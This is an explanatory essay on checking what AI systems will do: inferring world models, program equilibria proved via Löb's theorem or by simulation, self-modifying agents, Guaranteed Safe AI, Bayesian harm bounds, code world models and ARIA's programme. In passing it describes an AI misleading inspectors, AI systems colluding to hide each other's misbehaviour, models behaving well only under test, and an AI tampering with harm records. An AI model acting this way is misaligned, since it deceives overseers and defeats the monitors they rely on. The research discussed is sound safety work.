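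If we don't know an AI's goal, its behaviour is consistent with many different beliefs. In the earlier example of honest and fraudulent sales, an AI that stays honest must believe that the chance of detection is at least 2/3. If undetected fraud were worth half as much to it, we could infer only that it believes the chance is at least 1/3.

An AI with aims of its own could also mislead inspectors. Suppose the robot knows that the door opens 30% of the time but wants them to think it rarely opens. It beeps from k = 1 upwards, and they record 10%. At k = 1 it gives up an 85% chance of success for a 15% chance. This violates the assumption about its failure rate, but inspectors cannot tell this from its first action alone. They could have it carry out both alternatives many times, but then they would be measuring the door directly.

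Inspectors who obtained the world model another way, for example from the network's internal activity, could combine it with the AI's behaviour to narrow down its possible aims, but might not be able to identify them exactly. Earlier research found that behaviour fully determines an agent's rewards only if it is optimal and observed in several environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even if a world model guides the agent.

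Inspectors could separate the world model from the AI and use it to check plans from any source, as they would use a world model built for verification. They would then only have to establish that the model's predictions are accurate, without determining the AI's aims. They could test the predictions against recorded events where records exist.

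## Programs that check each other by simulation or by proof

Inspectors who infer an AI's world model from its choices have to make assumptions about its goals. But a program's code fully determines its behaviour, so anyone who has the code can run it to see what it does, or try to prove what it will do. Game theorists study programs that check each other in these ways before they play a game. The programs use proof and simulation for the same task, and neither method is affected by an inaccurate model as long as the code each program reads is the code the other runs in the game.

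The game is the prisoner's dilemma, played once. Each player cooperates or defects, and earns the following:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other player does, but each player gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect.

Now suppose that each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then picks an action. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. One example is two copies of a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else meets defection and earns at most 1. This equilibrium is fragile. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the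 researcher Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one of the copies would make both programs defect.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, whose choice depends on what the other program does, not on how its code is written. FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

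Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "□P implies P", where □P means "there is a proof of P", then they also prove P.

A consistent set of axioms cannot prove, in general, that its own proofs are reliable, meaning that "□P implies P" for every P. If it could, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including the false ones.

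For two FairBots, let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". The argument is short:

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B implies A. Likewise, □A implies B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Therefore □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. The axioms can prove step 3 from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem they also prove "A and B".

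Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem explains how the programs avoid an endless circle. Let P be "both programs cooperate", and let □S mean "S has a proof". Using a technique of Gödel's, we can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "□S implies P". Suppose S has a proof. Then "□S implies P" has one too, and so does □S, because checking the proof of S is a routine calculation. Together these give a proof of P, which makes the programs cooperate, so P is true. This shows that □S implies P, which is equivalent to S. So we have proved S, and P follows. We never had to trace one program's search inside the other's.

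FairBot's search may go on forever if there is no proof to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits the search to proofs of at most k characters and proves that two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, includes the question of how large k has to be among its open problems.

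### Surprises and machine-checked proofs

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call the limited version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They asked audiences totalling about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do when playing each other, and around 95% guessed that the proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

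CUPOD reverses this rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. The outcome depends on which action the programs try to prove, so two CUPODs defect against each other, by the same argument with the actions swapped. This happens even though CUPOD seems friendlier, since it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) settles the question for one specific proof system. In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image, such as DUPOC and CUPOD, must therefore take opposite actions against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so DUPOC defects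 and CUPOD cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Claude models wrote most of the lines. The theorems establish what the programs would do, but nobody has run the proof searches, which would take far too long. Critch and colleagues note that the time a blind search takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But a program that tries a known proof first can finish in a fraction of a second.

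The outcome of some pairings is still unknown. One example is DUPOC against a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD. That program's search for a proof fails against DUPOC, so it cooperates. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it finds a short enough proof that the other program's search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists.

Duclaux and colleagues also warn that cooperation between programs can be bad for people. For example, two AI systems that are supposed to report each other's misbehaviour could both do better by keeping quiet. The researchers calculated what happens when programs have only partial information about which of eight programs they face. In one setting, no equilibrium was fully cooperative when this information removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached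 it.

### Cooperation by simulation

Instead of using a proof, a program can give its own code to the other program as input, run that program, and copy what it does. If both programs do this, each run starts another and none of them finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this by having the program cooperate with probability ε and otherwise run the other program and copy its action.

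When two such programs meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain by cooperating, and every earlier run copies that action, so both programs always cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 runs long on average, and about one chain in a hundred is longer than 90.

Suppose one player instead submits a program that defects with probability q. The ε program defects against it only if it runs a simulation, which has probability 1 − ε, and the simulated program defects, which has probability q. In this game, a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 if the other defects, so the deviator's expected payoff is

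2 + q − 2(1 − ε)q = 2 − q(1 − 2ε).

Deviating does not increase the deviator's payoff as long as ε is at most 1/2. This limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which give a limit of 2/3.

Against a program that always defects, the ε program cooperates 5% of the time. The defector earns 1.1 on average, and the ε program earns 0.95. FairBot avoids this loss. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain longer. With ε = 0.001, the chain averages 1,000 programs.

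The simulated program receives the same input as it would in the real game, so it cannot detect the simulation. This matters because a program that recognises a test can behave well only during the test, as some language models may do. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to avoid long chains by running the opponent against a stand-in that always cooperates. It fails because an opponent can recognise the stand-in, cooperate with it, and then defect in the real game.

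Programs that use proof can also cooperate with programs that use simulation. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows this for DUPOC and the ε program. If there is a proof that the ε program cooperates, DUPOC cooperates. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the ε program, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC. By Löb's theorem, the proof that DUPOC needs therefore exists.

This result leaves out running time. Unless the ε program cooperates outright, it has to run DUPOC's whole proof search. The forum post describes a program that allows one second for a simulation and defects if time runs out, so it can defect against an opponent that would have cooperated.

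### Outcomes that simulation cannot sustain

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the runs can multiply faster than they end. Let h be the probability that a run ever finishes. It finishes immediately with probability ε, and otherwise both of its simulations have to finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

For ε below 1/2, the probability of finishing is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, that is only about 5%.

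In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this problem by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program uses its random numbers to draw a depth, then runs the others with some of the numbers removed, so that they draw smaller depths. The simulations therefore cannot go deeper than the first program's draw. Saving and reusing the results of repeated runs also keeps the average running time finite.

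If all the programs have access to the same random numbers, they can sustain almost any outcome that one could hope for. Cooper and colleagues prove that it is enough for the players to be able to achieve the outcome together, and for each of them to get more than the others could hold them down to. Without shared random numbers, this is no longer true. Their example has three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces:

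- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing.
- If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. A lawyer hired by only one pirate cannot stop a defector.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs simulate it and hire a lawyer if the simulated program defects. Because their random numbers are independent, each hires a lawyer with probability 3/4, but both hire one with probability only 9/16. When the first pirate defects, he gets 9 × 9/16 + 14 × 7/16, or about 11.2. When he cooperates, he gets about 9.4. He averages 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by always cooperating. With shared random numbers, the other two programs could detect the defection in the same runs and hire the lawyer together.

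Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that run each other's code without reading it cannot sustain full cooperation in this game. Programs that check whether the others' code is identical to their own can, although they are fragile. Simulation therefore misses some information that reading the code provides. This limit does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma above, or to any other game where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff.

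### Agents that build their own successors

An agent that rewrites its own code also has to decide whether to trust a program that it can read. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, starts with axioms about its hardware, its environment and its own code. It switches to a new version of its code only after proving from these axioms that switching now has a higher expected payoff than continuing to search.

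Ben Goertzel's GOLEM, another theoretical design, tests candidate predictors against recorded events, then uses the best one to estimate how well each new version of the system would achieve its goal. This makes it easier to accept improvements, but a new version may create situations that are missing from the records.

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate, but it makes it harder for an agent that relies on proof to approve a successor. Suppose the agent and its successor use the same axioms and take an action only if they can prove it is safe. To approve the successor in general, the agent has to prove that if an action can be proved safe, it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe itself. As Filan explains, it then has little reason to build the successor.

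Finding a proof of cooperation makes a FairBot cooperate, but finding a proof that an action is safe does not make the action safe. An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

Running the successor avoids the need for such a proof. The usual objection is that an agent cannot fully simulate a successor more capable than itself. If it could work out what the successor would do in every situation, it could take those actions itself and would not need the successor. It therefore has to reason abstractly, for example by proving that the successor only takes actions that meet a certain condition.

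This objection is correct that an agent cannot predict everything its successor will do, but the agent can still run the successor on particular cases. A chess player cannot predict the moves of a much stronger program, but can give it a position and see what it plays. The program chooses the move, so the player needs enough computing power and time to run it but does not need to be as good at chess.

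A set of such cases gives only statistical evidence, and the remaining risk accumulates over generations. If each new version has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault that the tests miss, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 versions has one. A proof that each version preserves a property would not weaken over generations in this way, as long as the axioms remain true of the world.

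An agent that tests its successor must also be able to judge the results. In chess, the rules determine who has won, but elsewhere the agent may not recognise the harm in a plan that it could not have devised. The successor's code shows what it will do in a given situation, but the agent needs a model of the environment to predict what will happen as a result, and that model may contain errors.

### When the program is a neural network

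The programs in these theorems are short, and their decision rules are easy to find in the code. Language models are already fairly good at reading such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), where models write programs that play games for them, the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about this kind of code. This result doesn't show that they can read the weights of another neural network.

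Simulation still works if the other program is a network. Cooper and colleagues point out that the ε program can play against opponents that nobody can interpret. If a network acts at random, the ε program doesn't have to estimate how often it will cooperate, because copying its action from a single simulated run gives nearly the same rate. If the network picks an action without simulating its opponent, the chain of simulations also ends when it reaches the network.

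Proofs become much harder to find as networks grow. Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the program does, but a network with a billion parameters performs roughly two billion arithmetic operations for every token it reads or writes. A proof that lists them all would be far too long to find by blind search, and a shorter one would have to exploit some structure in the weights. Solvers have done this for aircraft controllers with 300 units, but large language models are millions of times bigger.

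The argument from Löb's theorem relies on the fact that a proof of one program's cooperation makes the other cooperate. We can read this directly from FairBot's code. A trained network might behave as if it followed the same rule, but the rule isn't written in its code, so someone would have to prove from the weights that the network follows it.

In the interview, Oesterheld also doubts that people can prove things about many programs in practice. Filan sees the theorems as a simplified picture of agents that have good reasons for their beliefs about each other but no strict proofs, and does not know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such agents. Critch and colleagues take a step in this direction with programs that each try to prove that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and then cooperate with probability q themselves. When two such programs meet, both cooperate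 with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 0.95. The programs still need a strict proof, but of a statement about a probability.

A program that uses proof or simulation also needs a guarantee that the network it examines is the one that will play. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing the information the other program receives about them, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. The same problem arises when the other side can see only a network's answers to a fixed set of test questions, because the network may act differently on any other input.

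## Guaranteed Safe AI and proofs about learned world models

Proving how a program's output will affect the world requires both the program's code and a model of its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing or learning such a model for an AI, then proving that the AI behaves acceptably in it. This combines the two routes to a verdict, because the result is a proof whose axioms come from a model. The paper's 17 authors include Joseph Halpern, who co-wrote the 1991 manifesto for model checking, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

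### World model, specification and verifier

The world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier looks for a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or for an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. An output takes effect only if the verifier passes it, so the AI can be a network that nobody understands. For the delivery robot, the world model would cover the building, the specification would rule out the stairwell, and the verifier would check each route before the robot sets off.

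Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read, such as a video generator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes established scientific models seriously |
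| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The proof covers every possible world |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" places hand-built models at level 4 or 5 of its scale for world models, which seems too high. The flight equations for ACAS Xu describe the physics well, but Bak and Tran's check still assumed that the intruder aircraft never turns.

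The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language, and at level 7 the specification encodes everything people might want. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where testers know how much they have left uncovered. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Audits of language models with Petri would rank at about level 4, which includes automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

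### Trusting a model that nobody wrote by hand

People can't write accurate models of economies, ecosystems or each other, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to make a learned model trustworthy. In one, language models write the world model as a program that includes probabilities. People can read and correct such a program, unlike the weights of a video generator. The main difficulty will probably be making the program's predictions accurate.

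A learner can also keep many models instead of one. A network fitted to data often makes confident mistakes in situations the data don't cover. A Bayesian learner gives each model a probability based on how well it explains the data, and becomes uncertain where the probable models disagree. Doing this exactly takes too much computation, so researchers train networks to approximate it.

Sometimes even the probabilities are unknown. Nobody can predict what a person in the corridor will do, but the model can allow the person to move in any direction at up to running speed. The verifier then has to prove the property for every such movement. This is called overapproximation, and it causes false alarms; if the model lets people do anything at all, no plan will pass.

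The last safeguard is a run-time monitor, which compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. With a good backup, the verifier only has to show that over the next step or two the system will stay in states from which the backup can bring it to safety. The monitor can still be too late. The delivery robot can turn back if it sees the open fire door, but the backup can't help if the monitor detects no disagreement until the robot is falling.

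Dalrymple and colleagues allow for remaining errors in the world model by using the same bound as for the delivery robot, so someone still has to establish a limit on the model's error at each step.

### A limit on harm when the true model is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a safety bound for a learner that keeps many models, which they call theories. They compare the theories to a committee with one member who is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, so it is safer to follow the most pessimistic member who is still credible.

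To decide which theories are credible, rank them by their probability given the data, highest first. A theory is credible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Let P* be the probability that the learner gave the true theory before seeing any data. If α is less than δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

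true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted by any credible theory.

The proof uses the quantity 1/(current probability of the true theory), which starts at 1/P*. New data never raise this quantity on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δP*, which is more than α. In that case, the true theory always stays credible, because the combined probability in the definition is at most 1.

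Suppose the delivery robot's learner starts with three equally likely theories about the fire door, and the data then change their probabilities:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Predicted risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| The door is always shut | 90% | 0% |
| The door is open on some evenings | 9% | 5% |
| The door is open on most evenings | 1% | 40% |

The average risk is 0.85%. For a bound that holds with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. With α = 0.015, the second theory is still credible but the third no longer is, so the bound is 5%. For 99% probability, α must be below 0.0033, which makes the third theory credible again and raises the bound to 40%.

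The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list. If no theory on the list allows for the door opening, all of them could predict that the route is safe. Adding theories makes the list more likely to contain the true one, but it also lowers the initial probability of each, so α must be smaller and the bound becomes more conservative.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 1,024 possible theories. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions, each described by ten features that are on or off. Some features are worth a point, and the agent has to learn which. If its reward, which includes random noise, exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the episode. Safety therefore conflicts with reward, as it may for a company seeking higher profits. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk is too high.

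With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely blew up but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often blew up. With values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk and had no such guarantee. The experiment shows that the bound can be safe, but does not yet show that it is useful.

Another difficulty is that the data contain only recorded harm. The theories "this causes harm" and "this causes harm to appear in the records" fit equally well as long as the records are correct. If the AI tampers with the records, later data fit the second theory better. Bengio and colleagues suggest blocking the first act of tampering. Before any tampering occurs, both theories probably remain credible if α is small enough, and tampering itself can count as harm under the first. Bengio and colleagues leave open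 how to compute the probabilities at scale, and how to stop an agent from finding errors in the risk estimate, as robot policies found errors in video simulators.

### World models written as code

Language models can already write world models as programs. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on OpenWorld, a framework for domains with known laws, such as inventories or patient queues. A user declares the state, actions and rules in ordinary language, and a language model writes a program that computes the next state. OpenWorld accepts the program if it runs properly and preserves the declared invariants in a set of test cases.

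In three test worlds, the accepted programs exactly reproduced all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one error in every run. A small network trained on 10,000 transitions failed every test in which the numbers were ten times larger than usual, while the programs passed them all.

However, a program can preserve the invariants and still be incorrect. When a small, 3-billion-parameter language model wrote the programs, OpenWorld accepted all of them, although none was right in every case. Schwoebel and colleagues say that any remaining error lies in the specification and in perception, the step that turns observations into the model's variables. If the declared rules are subtly wrong, the program will still follow them.

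A much stricter test on sampled transitions can also miss errors. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had GPT-5-series models write the rules of board games as code. The usual test plays random games and accepts the code if it predicts every transition correctly. One game had a tiebreak that decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program without this rule could pass the test with 100% accuracy, and it was also correct on more than 98% of the states that a planner visited when using it. Yet a player that planned with an equivalent incomplete model scored 40.4% against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match.

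The expected damage is

cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)^N,

where r is the share of random games that trigger the rule and N is the number of games in the test. The second factor is the probability that the test misses the rule. With r = 2.5%, a test of 40 games misses it 36% of the time, and a test of 100 games misses it 8% of the time. A rule that random play triggers once in 10,000 games would almost always escape both tests.

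Giving the language models more examples did not repair the code. They translated rules they were given, but did not work out the missing rule even from examples chosen to show it. Changing the test helped more. In another game, a faulty program passed a test of 2,000 random games and then lost every real game. When Aguilar Martín replaced just one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner, the test exposed the fault.

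### Proving that a game cannot be won

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts without any declared rules and tests it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals aren't given. A Claude model explores a game and writes each suspected rule as a short program. If any recorded transition contradicts a rule, the agent has to revise or drop the rule before it can act again. It then merges overlapping rules, translates the result into Lean and proves facts about the game.

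In one game, buttons move coloured tiles, and the player wins when every slot holds a tile of the right colour. The agent found eleven rules for four kinds of button, then merged them into one because every button only rearranges the tiles. The number of tiles of each colour therefore never changes. When the researchers recoloured the only yellow tile, this invariant proved that no sequence of presses could put a yellow tile in the slot that needed one.

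The agent completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games, and Lean reproduced its winning sequence for each level. Pan and colleagues also tested whether the rules hold beyond the recorded play. On rearranged levels of the tile game, the rules predicted the next layout correctly in all 4,160 cases. When the researchers changed what a click does in a second game, the rules rejected all 4,031 transitions. A run-time monitor has to catch this kind of mismatch between the rules and the game's behavior. In a third game, the rules wrongly rejected up to 0.5% of valid transitions, so a monitor based on them would sometimes raise false alarms.

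The main experiment used two levels in which each action has a cost and the player has a limited budget. The cheapest wins cost 19 and 36, and the researchers set the budgets at 18 and 35. To prove that such a level is impossible, the agent assigns a number V(w) to each state w so that

V(w) ≤ cost of action a + V(w′)

for every legal action a, where w′ is the state that follows, and V is at most 0 in every winning state. Adding up these inequalities along any winning sequence shows that the sequence costs at least V(start). If V(start) is more than the budget, the level is impossible.

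All six runs produced a proof that Lean accepted. In four, the lowest cost of winning was the same in the learned model as in the real game. In the other two, the learned rules were too strict, which raised the lowest cost from 19 to 20 in one model and from 36 to 47 in the other. The conclusion of those two proofs, that the budget was too small, was still true of the real game, but only by luck. With a budget of 19, the first faulty model would have supported a valid proof that the level was impossible, even though it could be won in the real game.

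The researchers then told the agent only that a lower-cost win existed. It went back to the game, found its mistakes and proved the correct costs. In one case it had missed the rule that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had coding tools but not this method, and produced no such proofs in twelve runs.

Pan and colleagues also give a condition, called sufficient cover, under which a proof of impossibility in the model transfers to the real game. The model must reproduce, step by step, every optimal winning sequence of the real game. If the real game could be won, the model would then contain a win, contradicting the proof. This condition is weaker than overapproximation, which requires the model to include every real path.

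The condition is hard to check because it concerns winning sequences that people may never have seen. Pan and colleagues used the game's own program to check related conditions, and could extend five of the six proofs to the real game. No such program exists for a hospital or a power grid. The games are also deterministic and show the result of each action immediately.

### Whether the hard part has only moved

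In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a popular tool for testing Python programs, objects that Guaranteed Safe AI has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time studying the threats themselves and why each would or wouldn't be a problem. Engineers met the same limit when they used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered bugs in the code but not the physical landing or a faulty transistor.

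Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. An experiment by Pan and colleagues supports this. They put one wrong rule into a model of a game and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a transition that the model got wrong. Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs, and in 29 when it also had a list of the rules that the proof used. Explicit assumptions are easier to correct, but the reply doesn't show that anyone can get them right in an open environment.

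Supporters also argue that a model only has to cover what the specification concerns. To prove that a machine stays below 50 degrees, for example, an engineer needs only an upper limit on its temperature, not the exact value. How much this helps depends on the specification. In the dispute over DNA synthesis, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. But a biosafety board could judge the biology and approve a list of sequences, and engineers would then only have to prove that the machine makes nothing else. The objection still applies to the more ambitious system that Dalrymple and colleagues also describe, in which an AI verifies the risk of any given sequence.

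A better answer to Hatfield-Dodds's point about size is that the verifier doesn't have to examine the network. Verification tools cannot handle networks with billions of parameters, but the AI can submit a proof with each plan, and a small program can check it. Checking a proof takes little computation, even when finding it is very hard, and AI systems have become much better at finding proofs.

A similar answer applies to part of the argument from undecidability. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) bases *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Limiting the machines to a finite size doesn't make a general method possible, because no algorithm can list all the statements that hold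 in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita then proves that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying program, whether a safe version will remain safe after its next change. Using a second general AI as a supervisor raises the same question about the supervisor.

These theorems concern verifiers that must give the right answer for every program. Engineers can instead design a system so that its safety can be proved, and have the verifier reject any system that comes without a proof. This verifier will reject some safe systems, but it never has to solve the general problem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can verify one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in a reasonable time, and regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. The theorems do not determine how much useful work a restricted system could do.

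Supporters concede that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open conversation, and that it works best in fields with a solid scientific basis, such as power grids. It therefore offers little protection against an AI that manipulates people by talking to them. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that restricted AI is unstable, because anyone can turn a tool that only gives answers into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the reply. A verifier that checks an AI's outputs protects people only if the AI's owner chooses or is required to use it. Supporters reply that if powerful AI needs huge data centres, governments could regulate them. Supporters also want infrastructure with proofs that no AI can subvert it, because small models may become dangerous too, but engineers would still have to build it.

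### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. In its first thesis, from 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying gatekeeper.

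Shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded expectations, and that general AI systems would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to verification tools.

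ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for applications in physical systems. It states on its *Safeguarded AI* page that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds in the new thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient. Both statements support the objection about instability, since a gatekeeper does little good if people can get equally powerful AI without one.

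Under its new thesis, the programme plans to build an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents can produce software and designs together with proofs about them. The work includes a common language for models that combine computer code, physical motion, chance and neural networks. It also includes software that lets many agents store and check proofs in parallel. Other parts of the programme cover ways for people to review the results, run-time monitoring, and who should decide which risks are acceptable.

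The first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA says it chose this field because AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks and because results come faster in information technology. A US military research programme had also shown that verified software can resist attack. A funding call that closed in July 2026 sought some teams to build and verify critical components and others to try to break them.

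Software also suits the method because people write the rules that a computer follows, so much of the world model already exists. But these rules don't cover the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its thesis still lists power grids, supply chains and clinical trials as later uses. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The thesis also lists as unsolved the problem of how people who receive a proof from someone else can know that it describes the system they actually have.
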